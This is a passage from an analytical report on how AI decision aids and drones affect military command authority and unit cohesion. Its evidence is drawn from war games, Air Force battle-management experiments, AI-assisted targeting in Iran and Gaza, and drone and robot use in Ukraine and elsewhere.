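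Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They do not report how long a team without AI took to notice a similar mistake, so the game cannot show that Donovan made this team slower. It does show one way staff can come to defer to an AI during a discussion. The observation is still relevant now that newer models have replaced GPT-4o. A better model would make fewer mistakes of this kind, but a player could still cite its approval when it made one.

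### The exercise in which nobody mentioned Taiwan

On 1 July 2025, Army strategists on their basic course worked out how the United States should respond to a Chinese cyber-attack, again using Donovan. They settled on a policy far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they were not simply following it. But neither they nor the AI mentioned Taiwan. The lead facilitator remarked that students had been leaving Taiwan out of their proposals since it stopped being a popular news topic.

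Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can reason only from patterns in past data and cannot reason abductively, which they define as drawing inferences about problems that have no precedent. They attribute this to how engineers build the models and think prompting will not overcome it.

The Taiwan exercise is an odd example. American strategists have written about China and Taiwan for decades, and GPT-4o's training data must have included a great deal of that writing, yet the model did not bring up Taiwan. The officers did not bring it up either, though Wilcox and Metcalf do not doubt the officers' capacity for abductive reasoning. The scenario had not mentioned Taiwan, and the model might have raised it if instructed to list regional issues that the team had overlooked.

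A later result also undercuts the general claim that a model cannot, by its design, find anything new. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The answer could not have been in the training data, because nobody knew it. Mathematics is very different from command, though, since in Pfaff's terms a proof is a puzzle and an enemy general's intentions are a mystery.

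In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) gave four newer commercial models the college's oral examination for senior officers. All four passed, with average grades from B+ to A, although the examiners had given them no course materials. Boyce and colleagues argue that the impromptu questions come closer to testing abductive reasoning than ordinary benchmarks do. They also say their results support Wilcox and Metcalf's finding that AI fails at abductive reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with all four models passing.

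Unlike a war game, an examination does not require anyone to carry out the answers, but one of the examiners' observations is relevant to the July team. They found it difficult to steer ChatGPT away from an answer once it had settled on one. A staff that has anchored on an AI's plan and asks the same AI to revise it may get much the same plan back.

### Corrections in both directions at Fort Leavenworth

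Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) gives a fuller record of who overruled whom. On 12 November 2025, two groups of 16 officers played a campaign in the Indo-Pacific with AI as the umpire. They entered each unit's task and position in a spreadsheet, and the software estimated losses, fuel stocks and what each side had discovered. The officers checked the result for 60 to 90 seconds before the next turn.

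The officers repeatedly overruled the AI. When it underestimated the enemy's missile salvos, they made the enemy deadlier. This hurt their own side, so they were not just disputing results they disliked. They also enforced a rule that supply units could not move without orders. In the sixth turn, the AI corrected the officers by identifying a fuel shortage at a staging base that those planning supplies had missed.

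Optimists about human–machine teams hope that each side will catch the other's mistakes, as happened here. It would be useful to know how the supply planners felt when a machine found their mistake in front of colleagues, and whether those colleagues trusted them less afterwards. The officers also had tables of missile effects to check the software against, and two hours' training that covered how to override it.

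The two groups using AI completed nine full turns in under three hours, while groups without AI completed one or two. The article gives nine as the total for both groups, so each may have completed fewer. It also equates the nine turns with 900 ordinary ones because the software ran each turn many times with different random outcomes, but these repetitions did not give officers more decisions to make. Two instructors and four students wrote the article, and Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, describes the game as the work of students and instructors, so the praise comes from people close to the game.

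*AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the college has also used a language model to play the higher headquarters in an exercise. Many of the Finnish officers disliked the idea of a machine giving orders to people. Instructors could plant a flawed order in such an exercise to test whether officers question a machine as readily as they would a general.

### Marine students who preferred to ask one another

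*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four planning exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in the 2024–2025 academic year. A few students had a language model. They used it most early on, when gathering ideas, and least when working in their own speciality. For example, an Army artillery officer was much keener to consult it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner.

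When students had questions, they tended to ask one another rather than the AI. Chapa and Cantu treat this as an obstacle and recommend requiring teams to consult the AI at set points. The habit is encouraging for cohesion, though, because Australian officers said that planning together gave them a sense of common purpose and obligation. Wilcox and Pfaff warn that people would lose some of the benefit of planning if they were removed from it.

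The students' preference may not last. Most had no access to the tool, and many who did struggled to get anything useful from it. If every desk had a much better model, an officer may find it quicker to ask it than to interrupt the captain in the next chair.

### Three staffs designed around AI

The staff colleges added AI to teams organised in the usual way. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a CSIS study from July 2025, asked how armies might organise a staff around AI agents from the start. Most Western headquarters divide their staff into sections for intelligence, operations, logistics and so on, an arrangement with roots in Napoleon's time. Jensen and Strohmeyer compared three replacements:

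- The networked staff keeps the sections but shrinks them and gives each an AI agent. The intelligence agent predicts what the enemy might do and passes this to the agent that plans strikes. People in the sections review the results before the commander sees them.
- The relational staff has competing clusters of agents, each of which writes a whole plan. A commander might ask one cluster for a defence and another for an early attack, then choose between them.
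- The adaptive staff is a small group of people working with a planning agent. Other agents check the plan against supplies, readiness and enemy movements and send back corrections, and the commander steers the plan as it changes.

The researchers held three workshops with experienced officers and used language models to help develop and test the staff designs. They then used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to evaluate each design against three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a mass strike by missiles and other weapons, and a landing. The adaptive staff scored highest in these evaluations.

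The main attraction of the adaptive staff was its feedback loops, which let people adjust the plan as conditions changed. It also held up best against Chinese attempts to disrupt command. The networked staff could break down if an enemy cut the links between agents, or if its sections pursued different priorities and nobody could resolve the conflict. The relational staff depended on a few highly trained people whom an enemy could kill, blackmail or cut off.

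The scores are language models' predictions of how imaginary staffs would perform in these campaigns, which no human staff played. Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge that the predictions were often based on the assumption that the AI would work, for example by finding patterns in Chinese naval movements in time to anticipate a blockade. The three models were also trained on much of the same public writing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges. The Pentagon's AI office supported the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which makes Donovan. Jensen and Strohmeyer call for games in which competing staff designs face the same threats, which would be a much better test.

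Commanders keep formal authority in all three staff designs, but their influence differs. In the networked staff, the commander chooses among recommendations that human specialists have checked. In the relational staff, the commander has the widest choice but gets the least help. For example, there is no intelligence captain to point out that the ground is too soft for guns, so the commander must know enough to ask about the ground.

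The adaptive staff looks closest to mission command, since the commander sets a direction and corrects it as events unfold. That works only if people can keep up with the changes. If agents revise the plan every few minutes, the company carrying it out may assume that the latest version reflects the commander's wishes when the commander approved only an earlier one.

### The Air Force's battle management experiments

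The US Air Force has gone further in testing AI with human operators. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first of a series of experiments in Las Vegas known as DASH. The participants were mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets. Henley, who works in public affairs for the 505th Command and Control Wing, wrote most of the official accounts.

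In Air Force tests of AI in summer 2025, crews had to choose a weapon for each target. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that some of the AI's options would not have worked, such as a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. Overall, the software was about as accurate as people, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

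In September 2025, American, British and Canadian operators wrote whole plans, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports how many were "viable and tactically valid". A larger experiment in May 2026 combined three stages of the work, but Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* gives only a captain's estimate of the time saved.

| Task | People without AI | AI, or people using it |
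|---|---|---|
| Choosing weapons, summer 2025 | 16 minutes, 3 options | About 8 seconds, 10 options |
| Writing plans, September 2025 | About 19 minutes, 48% valid | Under a minute, 97% valid for the best tool |
| Combined work, May 2026 | 50 to 60 minutes for one tasking | Five or six taskings in about the same time |

The 97 and 48 percent figures compare the best of several tools with people's typical performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, also cautioned in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately gave operators problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

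The operators and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and data on missiles and jammers. The operators forgot some of it under pressure. The company with the best tool had reworked the spreadsheets and text so that its software could use them. The 97 percent result was therefore partly due to human preparation, and the operators might have done better than 48 percent if someone had prepared the material as carefully for them.

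Writing such a plan is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of battle management. If software performed each step correctly 97 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, about two-thirds of plans would pass through all 13 without a mistake. People checking the work could catch some of the mistakes if they had time. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

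Too many options can weaken a commander's influence even when most are good. In the weapons experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody could read them all, so a person or a machine has to shorten the list. Ohlund compares a battle manager to a staff officer who prepares options for a general, and wants computers to do that work so that the right commander receives "the highest quality menu of decisions".

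When an autonomous system draws up the list of options, the general still makes the choice, but only from that list. This was also true when staff officers wrote the list, but a general could ask them why an option was missing and learn over time which officers left out the risky ones.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in September 2025, was sceptical of the tools at first but came to trust them. Nguyen described some of their output as "about 80% solutions" and the AI as a solid starting point. The War College team had also wanted Donovan to provide a starting point. Officers' ability to recognise the missing 20% probably matters most. This is harder in unfamiliar fields, where the Marine students were keenest to use AI.

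The 2026 results are harder to assess, partly because the captain's team in May had also practised for a week and developers had been improving the tools throughout. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). In July 2026 a Space Force officer led a mixed crew while the organisers changed the rules of engagement during play. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that good tools can free people's attention for other work, but gives no error rate.

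Participants also commented on cohesion within the crews. Major Erik Murdock of the Space Force said that integration "happens naturally" when a joint team has common objectives and shared tools. The commander of the squadron that hosted the experiments told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that crews devised their own machine aids and united around them. Both remarks fit King's argument that shared practice can unite people who do not know each other well. But the experiments, held over two weeks in Las Vegas, put fairly little strain on the crews' loyalty.

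### Allied exercises and other games in 2026

*Underground op at Charing Cross*, an article in the British Army's magazine *Soldier*, describes a June 2026 exercise in which the British-led headquarters of a NATO corps used similar software, Asgard Decide. It could help an analyst reduce 1,000 images of enemy targets to the 20 that mattered. The commander would then depend on the software having been right to exclude the other 980, much as the soldier Shevchenko depended on the DELTA system.

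In a more direct test of delegation, the British defence laboratory Dstl (2026) asked participants to review decisions by a "lead medic" and say whether they would trust that medic enough to delegate to them. The medic was an AI that either shared or did not share the participant's way of making decisions, which participants learned only afterwards. The design could separate objections to a medic's priorities from objections to machines, but the analysis was still to come in March.

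In April 2026 the US Army ran a tabletop exercise with Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies, set during a cyber war in 2027. Breaking Defense reports that the organisers wanted to know whether human involvement should vary with the situation. If it did, senior leaders could decide in advance when defensive AI agents may act without human approval, and the officer on duty would lose some influence.

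The Air Force's GE 26 war game in March 2026 was much larger, with more than 150 participants, including allies. It also introduced a human–machine platform called WarMatrix. ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* (2026) lists the game's subjects as concepts, capabilities and force design, but not relations between commanders and subordinates.

*Artificial Intelligence Opportunities and Risks for Defence & Wargaming* (Mouat, 2025) recalls an older exercise in which 40 colonels and one-star officers on a British course planned a humanitarian intervention in Somalia. Mouat says their solutions varied widely and were much better as a result, and worries that optimising plans makes them predictable and fragile. If every staff consults the same model, a commander's own style could have less effect on the plan, even if nobody defers to a particular recommendation.

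### War games as evidence

A game can reveal behaviour that its organisers did not think to ask about. Cadets defended a plan because the machine had approved it, which no survey would have asked about. Games also show how people react to one another under pressure, as when the Leavenworth officers corrected the AI and it then found their fuel shortage.

War games and staff exercises are a poor way to measure how often a problem occurs. If a team wrongly defers to AI in one game out of ten, an organiser who runs five games has a 59 percent chance of never seeing it, and one who sees it in the first game may think it is common. Organisers also tend to change the scenario, the software and the players between games, which makes it hard to combine the results.

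Fear is mostly missing from war games too. Players may worry about looking foolish, but nobody expects to die or to write to a dead soldier's parents. Mouat's slides quote Clausewitz's observation that friction separates real war from war on paper. In war, the officer who checks the AI's plan may have slept only three hours, and the radio may not work.

Authority is also artificial in most of these games. At a staff college, a major who plays the commander for an afternoon cannot promote, punish or endanger the other majors in the class. A game can show whether that major changed the AI's plan, but it is much less able to show whether soldiers would follow a commander who never changed one. Games also reveal little about bonds that take months of shared work to form, since most games end within days.

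None of these games has produced a published, direct measure of command authority or unit cohesion. The closest attempt was in the summer 2025 weapons experiment, when the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on workload and "teaming dynamics". In its account, the Department of War says only that the findings confirmed AI could speed up decisions while keeping people at the centre, which is too vague to show whether the crews trusted one another more or less.

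Scale AI, which sells software for these games, also considers the evidence inadequate. Its *Agentic Warfare* calls experiments with AI in war games "weakly instrumented" and proposes that every major game using AI compare staffs with and without it. The comparison would cover planning speed, plan quality, risk identification and performance under pressure. Organisers could also measure authority and cohesion with little extra effort by asking the planners, before and after the game, how far they trusted one another and whose decisions they thought they were carrying out.

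## What has been observed in units using AI and drones

Armies have used AI or drones on a large scale in the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, amid danger and exhaustion that war games lack. But they keep most of the records secret, so much of the public evidence comes from anonymous officials. Far more of this evidence is about command authority than about unit cohesion.

### A target's path through Maven

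The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, is the US military's main program for finding targets and planning strikes on them. A Pentagon official said it has more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher under some trees. Image-recognition software marks the object as a probable launcher, and Maven shows it on a map alongside drone video, radar tracks and other reports of the same place. An analyst checks the identification and nominates the launcher as a target. Other staff confirm the location, look for civilians nearby and take legal advice. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven also helps to rank targets and choose weapons. It might suggest a rocket battery that is in range and has ammunition. The commander, or an officer with delegated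 authority, approves or rejects the strike.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff can do much of this by clicking and dragging within one program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. But the commander may never learn of a launcher that the software missed or ranked four-hundredth.

The best-known measure of the change comes from the Georgetown study of XVIII Airborne Corps that Pfaff cited. According to Kahn and colleagues' account of the study, about 20 people using Maven performed comparably to a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison probably overstates the software's effect, because the corps developed its methods largely in exercises, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war, and the larger number includes support staff.

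If the two groups did the same work, each person in the smaller one handled a hundred times as many targets. Many of the 2,000 were probably passing on reports or retyping coordinates, and a commander loses little human judgement by giving that work to software. But someone who plots a position by hand occasionally notices that it is wrong.

Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that a targeting officer could sign off on about 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. She also reported that the corps's human analysts correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. These figures are more than two years old, and the software may have improved since. Because Maven made more mistakes than the analysts at the time, the 45 seconds the officer had to check each target mattered a good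 deal.

### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), it had struck more than 13,000 targets by mid-April and had used AI to synthesise intelligence, help set priorities and assemble strike packages. That is an average of about 290 or more a day. The military had prepared many of the targets long before the war, so this rate alone is not evidence that commanders had stopped making decisions. Knowing how many of the software's recommendations commanders rejected would help in judging this.

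Accounts differ on what the AI recommended. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not create targets directly, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. An officer still has to work out what a point of interest is, whereas with a finished target the main task is to find a reason to refuse it. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes key details of the war, including which decisions the military is automating, as largely hidden from the public.

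Hours before the strikes on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, used it anyway. Claude was so deeply built into the Pentagon's systems that removing it would take months. The president had full authority to give the order, but earlier purchasing decisions determined how soon it could take effect, so Claude could remain in use without anyone defying him.

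### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Michigan Public (2026) reported that at least 165 civilians died, many of them children. Iranian state media gave a total of 182. A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, and the military opened a formal investigation.

The public evidence points to a years-old mistake. The school was less than a hundred yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had once been inside the same compound. Air Force Times reported Amnesty International's finding that a wall separated the two by 2016. The school also had its own website. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The building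 apparently stayed in the database as a naval facility.

Some officers may have had a chance to catch the probable intelligence error behind the deadly 2026 strike on a school in Minab. Three sources told CNN that the military had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also traced the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

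AI's role in the school strike is still unsettled. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources also blamed people. These sources were mostly anonymous, and anyone who runs or bought Maven has a reason to clear it, but the 2019 note supports their explanation. The investigation's findings reached Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In July, lawmakers were demanding that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

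AI could have contributed to the deaths even if it did not create the error. A program that assembles a thousand targets for one day can put an old database entry in front of a commander faster than anyone can recheck it. But armies made this mistake before they had such programs. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because American databases still listed the embassy at its former address. Semafor notes that comparing satellite pictures of Minab with older ones would have revealed the new walls and a separate entrance. Software is good at such comparisons, so using AI to make them might have saved the school.

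If the CNN report is right, people made the most important decision, which was to go ahead without rechecking. Lawfare also attributes the problem to the Pentagon's choices, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) attributes it to a failure to take all feasible precautions. That would make Minab a failure of command policy, though the officer who approved the strike may have had little real influence over it. A commander looking at a target labelled as a naval facility, next to an actual one, had nothing on the screen to question.

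Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, because AI shortens the time in which anyone can step in, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing was almost certainly the one announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which listed five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. None of those listed was a serving commander or targeting officer, so the hearing is better evidence of what informed critics fear than of what happens in a headquarters.

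### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known claim that officers rubber-stamp an AI's choices comes from Israel. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, published by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, treats these reports as a warning that humans can remain nominally in charge while machines shape their decisions. The Israeli military denied that Lavender was a list of people to kill, and says that analysts check each target and that only a commander can approve an attack.

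Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a 2024 article by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post similarly describes commanders setting the mission and limits of autonomous weapons, and the confidence level required before the weapons act.

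Commanders could have set the threshold, and junior officers could still have rushed the checks. Abraham's own sources said the army approved wide use of Lavender's output after checking a sample and finding it about 90 percent accurate, which was a command decision, even if a terrible one.

A hypothetical example shows how reviewing officers lost influence. Suppose a program lists 1,000 people at a strict threshold, 50 of them by mistake, and 5,000 at a looser one, 500 of them by mistake. A senior commander who chooses the looser threshold adds 450 mistaken names with a single decision. Reviewing all 5,000 names takes about 28 hours at 20 seconds each, or 1,000 hours at 12 minutes each. The reviewing officers can correct very few of the mistakes unless they have enough time.

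On this reading, Lavender carried out the senior commanders' policy, and the officers below them lost most of their discretion. The experiment in which Israeli personnel were warier of AI than of human analysts does not contradict this, because its participants were under no such policy. The two accounts suggest different remedies. Training might help if officers trusted Lavender too much. But if they were following a policy that left them 20 seconds, scepticism would not have been enough unless the policy changed or they were willing to disobey it.

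The captain of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, relying on frightened sailors who told him it was descending towards the ship, when the ship's Aegis system correctly showed it climbing. The flight lasted about seven minutes. Keeping a human in charge did not protect the passengers, even though the captain had complete authority over the decision.

### Drone video and battle software in Ukraine and Russia

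Video has affected who commands in Ukraine more than AI has. Ukrainian units stream live video from small drones to command posts through the DELTA system and commercial services such as Discord. Journalists have often shown battalion and brigade officers in basements, watching a handful of soldiers on a screen and telling them by radio which way to turn. Russian officers do the same with assault groups of two or three soldiers.

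Drones make larger groups easy to find, so a platoon of 30 now commonly holds its ground in ten positions of three soldiers. The lieutenant can be in only one position, and may die walking to another, which leaves nine groups with no officer beside them. The officer in the basement looks like the tactical general that Johnson warned about, but is not taking those nine groups away from a leader on the spot. The officer can also see the Russian soldiers behind the next hedge, which the group on the ground cannot.

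Ukrainian officers have complained bitterly about interference from above, but they seldom name drones as the main cause. In 2025 Bohdan Krotevych, a former chief of staff of the Azov brigade, accused the head of the armed forces of micromanagement. In May that year Oleksandr Shyrshyn, a battalion commander in the 47th Brigade, asked to leave the post and publicly called the battalion's orders stupid. Both blamed the habits of senior generals. Soviet-trained armies had those habits long before anyone could watch a platoon from the air, and good video gives such generals more to interfere with. These complaints come from a few outspoken officers, and nobody seems to have counted how often a senior commander with a video feed overrules the leader on the spot.

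Russia has been introducing Svod, a software system meant to decentralise decisions. It combines reports from drones, reconnaissance and other sensors into one picture for commanders and forward units. The analyst Kateryna Bondar, cited by Project Ploughshares, considers Svod less centralised than the networks the United States and its allies have tried to build. Military analysts say Russia introduced it partly because its officers could not make timely decisions in individual engagements.

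Svod's design is evidence of what Russia wants, but Project Ploughshares describes the rollout only as "reported". A battalion commander with a better picture of the battlefield will see opportunities sooner, but will still wait for orders if superiors punish people who move without them. Project Ploughshares also notes that an enemy may feed the network false data.

A Ukrainian government scheme has shifted influence over drone teams from their commanders to a ministry, without any AI choosing targets. Units upload video of their strikes and earn points, which they can spend on more drones and other equipment in an online market. The government can raise the reward for a type of target when its priorities change. A drone team may therefore have priorities from both its commander and the ministry. A brigade commander who wants the team to watch a quiet road all day is asking it to give up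 points. The commander can still order this, but cannot overrule the ministry that sets the rewards.

### Crews who fly from another continent

There is less evidence on cohesion, and the longest record comes from American crews of large drones such as the Predator and Reaper. A pilot and a sensor operator sit side by side, often in Nevada, with intelligence staff connected to them. Crew members may kill someone in Afghanistan and pick up their children from school an hour later.

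Researchers have mostly studied drone crews' mental health. In 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared 709 US Air Force drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for factors such as age and previous deployments, they found no significant difference between the two groups' rates of mental-health diagnoses. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 drone operators in 2014 and found that 4.3 percent reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, a lower rate than studies usually find among troops returning from deployment. In earlier surveys by Air Force psychologists, crews attributed much of their stress to long hours, changing shifts and staff shortages.

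These are good samples for the question the researchers asked, but mental health is a poor measure of cohesion. People can be well in a squadron whose members hardly know one another, or exhausted in a devoted crew. The studies also provide little evidence about autonomy, since people flew these aircraft and fired their weapons. Adding pilots would relieve the shift work without any change to the aircraft.

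The evidence is better on what other soldiers think of people who fight from a distance. In February 2013 the Pentagon announced a Distinguished Warfare Medal for drone operators and others who affected combat from far away, and ranked it above the Bronze Star. Veterans' groups were furious that it would outrank medals for people who had been under fire. Two months later the Pentagon cancelled it and replaced it with a small device to attach to existing medals. The objection was about danger, much like the ground controllers' preference for crewed aircraft when troops were under attack. Few objectors doubted that the operators were useful.

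### Bomb-disposal teams and their robots

Bomb-disposal technicians have worked beside robots for longer than almost any other soldiers. Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 of them from across the US military for her 2013 doctoral thesis. They described the robots as tools, there to be blown up instead of a person. But many also named their robots, and some felt angry or sad when they lost one. Carpenter worried that such feelings might one day make an operator hesitate to send a robot into danger.

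In the most famous example of attachment to a robot, reported by the Washington Post in 2007, a technician carried the remains of a robot called Scooby-Doo into a repair shop in Baghdad and wanted it repaired rather than replaced. Carpenter's interviews with technicians do not show that soldiers' loyalty will drift from people to machines. Some of the technicians mentioned holding funerals for robots. These funerals are a joke that a team makes together, so they may have brought the people closer.

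Carpenter did not compare teams with and without robots, and 23 volunteers cannot show how common these feelings are. The robots were also remotely controlled, with almost no autonomy, so their independence does not explain why people grew fond of them. Shared work and danger seem a likelier explanation.

The robots probably affected these teams most by keeping more of their members alive. Before, a technician in a heavy suit often had to walk up to a device alone while the others watched. With a robot, the team could stay together behind cover, look at the same screen and discuss what it showed. That should help cohesion, though the others no longer see someone take the risk on their behalf.

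### Infantry and drone teams in Ukraine

Ukraine has far more soldiers working with drones than any trial could recruit, but most of what outsiders know about cohesion among them comes from journalists and visiting analysts. This evidence is anecdotal, and the units that welcome visitors tend to be the better ones.

The accounts agree that infantry soldiers are isolated. Two or three may hold a cellar or dugout for weeks or even months, out of sight of the next position. Drones drop their food and water because a vehicle would be destroyed on the way. The soldiers endure plenty of hardship together but share almost none of it with the rest of the company. They depend completely on the drone pilot who supplies them, but may know that pilot only as a voice on the radio.

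Military sociologists who trace cohesion to shared hardship would expect soldiers in the same dugout to bond strongly with each other but only weakly with those outside it. King's emphasis on drill raises a different worry, because a group that loses a member every few weeks and cannot safely gather to train will never practise much together. Both effects would come from dispersion and losses rather than from autonomy. People flew most of the drones that forced the infantry to spread out, and artillery had already been driving soldiers apart for a century.

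Ukrainian drone pilots, like the crews in Nevada, steer by video and choose the target themselves. But the Ukrainian pilots are usually within a few kilometres of the front, often belong to the same brigade as the infantry, and are a priority target for Russian drone units. If infantry respect them more than American veterans respected the candidates for the medal, autonomy cannot be the reason, because the two aircraft are about equally autonomous. Distance from the front, danger and belonging to the same unit are more plausible explanations.

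Desertion figures from Ukraine are hard to use as evidence of how drones affect cohesion, because soldiers were under other pressures at the same time. Prosecutors opened more cases of desertion and unauthorised absence in the first ten months of 2024 than in the previous two years together, as drones were coming to dominate the front. The same months also brought heavy losses, compulsory mobilisation of older men and no fixed date for anyone's discharge. The journalist Yurii Butusov reported that about 1,700 soldiers of the new 155th Brigade had gone absent before it fired a shot, so the experience of fighting alongside drones cannot explain their absence.

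Ground robots have given some soldiers a reason to feel less abandoned. In November 2025 a Ukrainian medical battalion reported that one of its robots had brought out a wounded soldier who had been trapped for 33 days. Several earlier attempts had failed, but the battalion decided to keep trying, and using robots meant that it did not lose a crew each time. The battalion had good reason to publicise a success, and many such missions end with the robot destroyed. But soldiers are more willing to hold a position if they believe that someone will come for them.

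### Platoons that have tested ground robots

Western militaries have given robots to ordinary platoons under easier conditions, and have mostly reported on how the robots performed. US Marines took a four-legged load carrier called LS3, which they nicknamed Cujo, on an exercise in Hawaii in 2014. The Marine Corps shelved it the following year, mainly because its loud engine would have given away the unit's position. An Estonian infantry platoon took a tracked THeMIS carrier to Mali in 2019. Its maker, Milrem, reported that it covered about 1,200 kilometres in roughly 330 hours of use. These figures don't show whether the platoon quarrelled over who had to look after the vehicle.

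The US Army tried something closer to a mixed fighting unit at Fort Carson in 2020, when soldiers in two modified Bradley vehicles controlled four robotic vehicles. Trials like this last weeks, and participants know that engineers are watching and that no one is going to be killed. Research on how crews of armed robotic vehicles talk to each other is about the closest the published trials come to studying cohesion. Cujo gives some support to Galliott and Wyatt's prediction that a platoon would leave a distrusted robot behind, but the marines had good reason to distrust it and their superiors agreed.

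Trials compare platoons with and without a robot, but adding a robot also changes the soldiers' workload, danger and spacing, so the effect of autonomy is hard to isolate. Ukraine may offer a better test. Some of its attack drones now have software that keeps hold of a target for the last few hundred metres after jamming has cut the link. In a 2025 study, Bondar estimated that this raised the share of drones that hit from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A team that switches to these drones keeps the same members and works from the same cellar, at the same distance from the enemy. A researcher who asked members about one another before and after the switch could learn whether autonomy had affected their cohesion, though the higher hit rate would complicate the answer because success itself tends to bring a team closer.

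## Training and war-gaming as remedies

Galliott and Wyatt ended their survey of Australian cadets by proposing that every level of officer training get officers used to autonomous systems, and that small-unit leadership training include robots. They also wanted units of company size and smaller to run war games in which soldiers, sergeants and officers experiment with the machines. A unit without robots could play on a tabletop or use stand-in equipment, perhaps a radio-controlled car in place of a supply vehicle.

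The war games are meant to make soldiers comfortable with autonomous systems and willing to experiment, which should help if a platoon would otherwise leave a useful robot behind. They do less for command authority, because a lieutenant who has grown comfortable with a route-planning program may accept its mistakes more readily.

Governments already treat training as a remedy for automation bias. By October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration that, as Kahn and colleagues note, urges states to train personnel partly for this purpose. Researchers were less sure how to provide such training. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* summarises a 2021 report by the US National Academies that put research on calibrating people's expectations of machine teammates six to ten years away.

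### Training against deference

After watching a war-game team defend a flawed plan because the machine had approved it, Wilcox and Metcalf advised planners to think about a problem before consulting AI. A captain who has sketched a plan has something to compare the machine's answer with. But the organisers had discouraged that team from using AI at the start, and the team still accepted the first plan it received uncritically. A delay helps only if officers use it to think, so an instructor might have each of them write down a plan and its supply limits before anyone opens the program.

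Some experimental evidence supports this. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested interfaces that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by deciding for themselves first. People relied on wrong advice less than when the interface only explained the AI's advice, but they disliked the interfaces that helped most. But the West Point cadets also answered before seeing any advice, and they still followed about one wrong recommendation in twelve.

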